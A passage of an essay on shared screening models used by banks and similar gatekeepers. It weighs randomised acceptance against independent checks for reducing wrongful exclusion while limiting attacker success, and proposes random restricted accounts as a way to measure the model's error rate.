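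A regulator should therefore look at outcomes. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) do this with a systemic exclusion rate in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. Measuring that rate for banks raises the counting problem again, but a sample of applicants would be enough.

Jain, Creel and Wilson propose a lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims, following Broome's view of fairness. The lottery is meant for scarce goods such as kidneys, and bank accounts aren't scarce. But they also argue that acting on uncertain predictions without any randomness is unfair, and that argument applies to the microbiologist.

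Adding randomness to a shared model would be a poor trade-off, though. Suppose the ten banks in the earlier example use one model, and each accepts a random tenth of the people it flags. The number of innocent people without any account would fall from 500,000 to about 174,000, but an attacker who tried all ten banks would succeed 69% of the time instead of 10%. Ten independent checks would let the attacker in slightly less often, 65% of the time, and would leave almost no innocent person without an account. Real differences between checks therefore work much better than added randomness, but they are hard to preserve as models improve and their errors converge.

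Random selection would be more useful for measuring how often the model is wrong. The ten banks could offer restricted accounts to a random 1% of flagged people. Each person would get a single draw that applied at every bank, so applying repeatedly wouldn't improve anyone's odds. About 5,000 innocent people would get an account, along with four or five attackers. The developer would then have a record of what flagged people do when a bank accepts them. Some of the attackers might behave well for years, so an account with no sign of misuse wouldn't prove that its owner was harmless. A DNA supplier should not take part, because one shipment to the wrong customer could do more harm than the evidence would justify.
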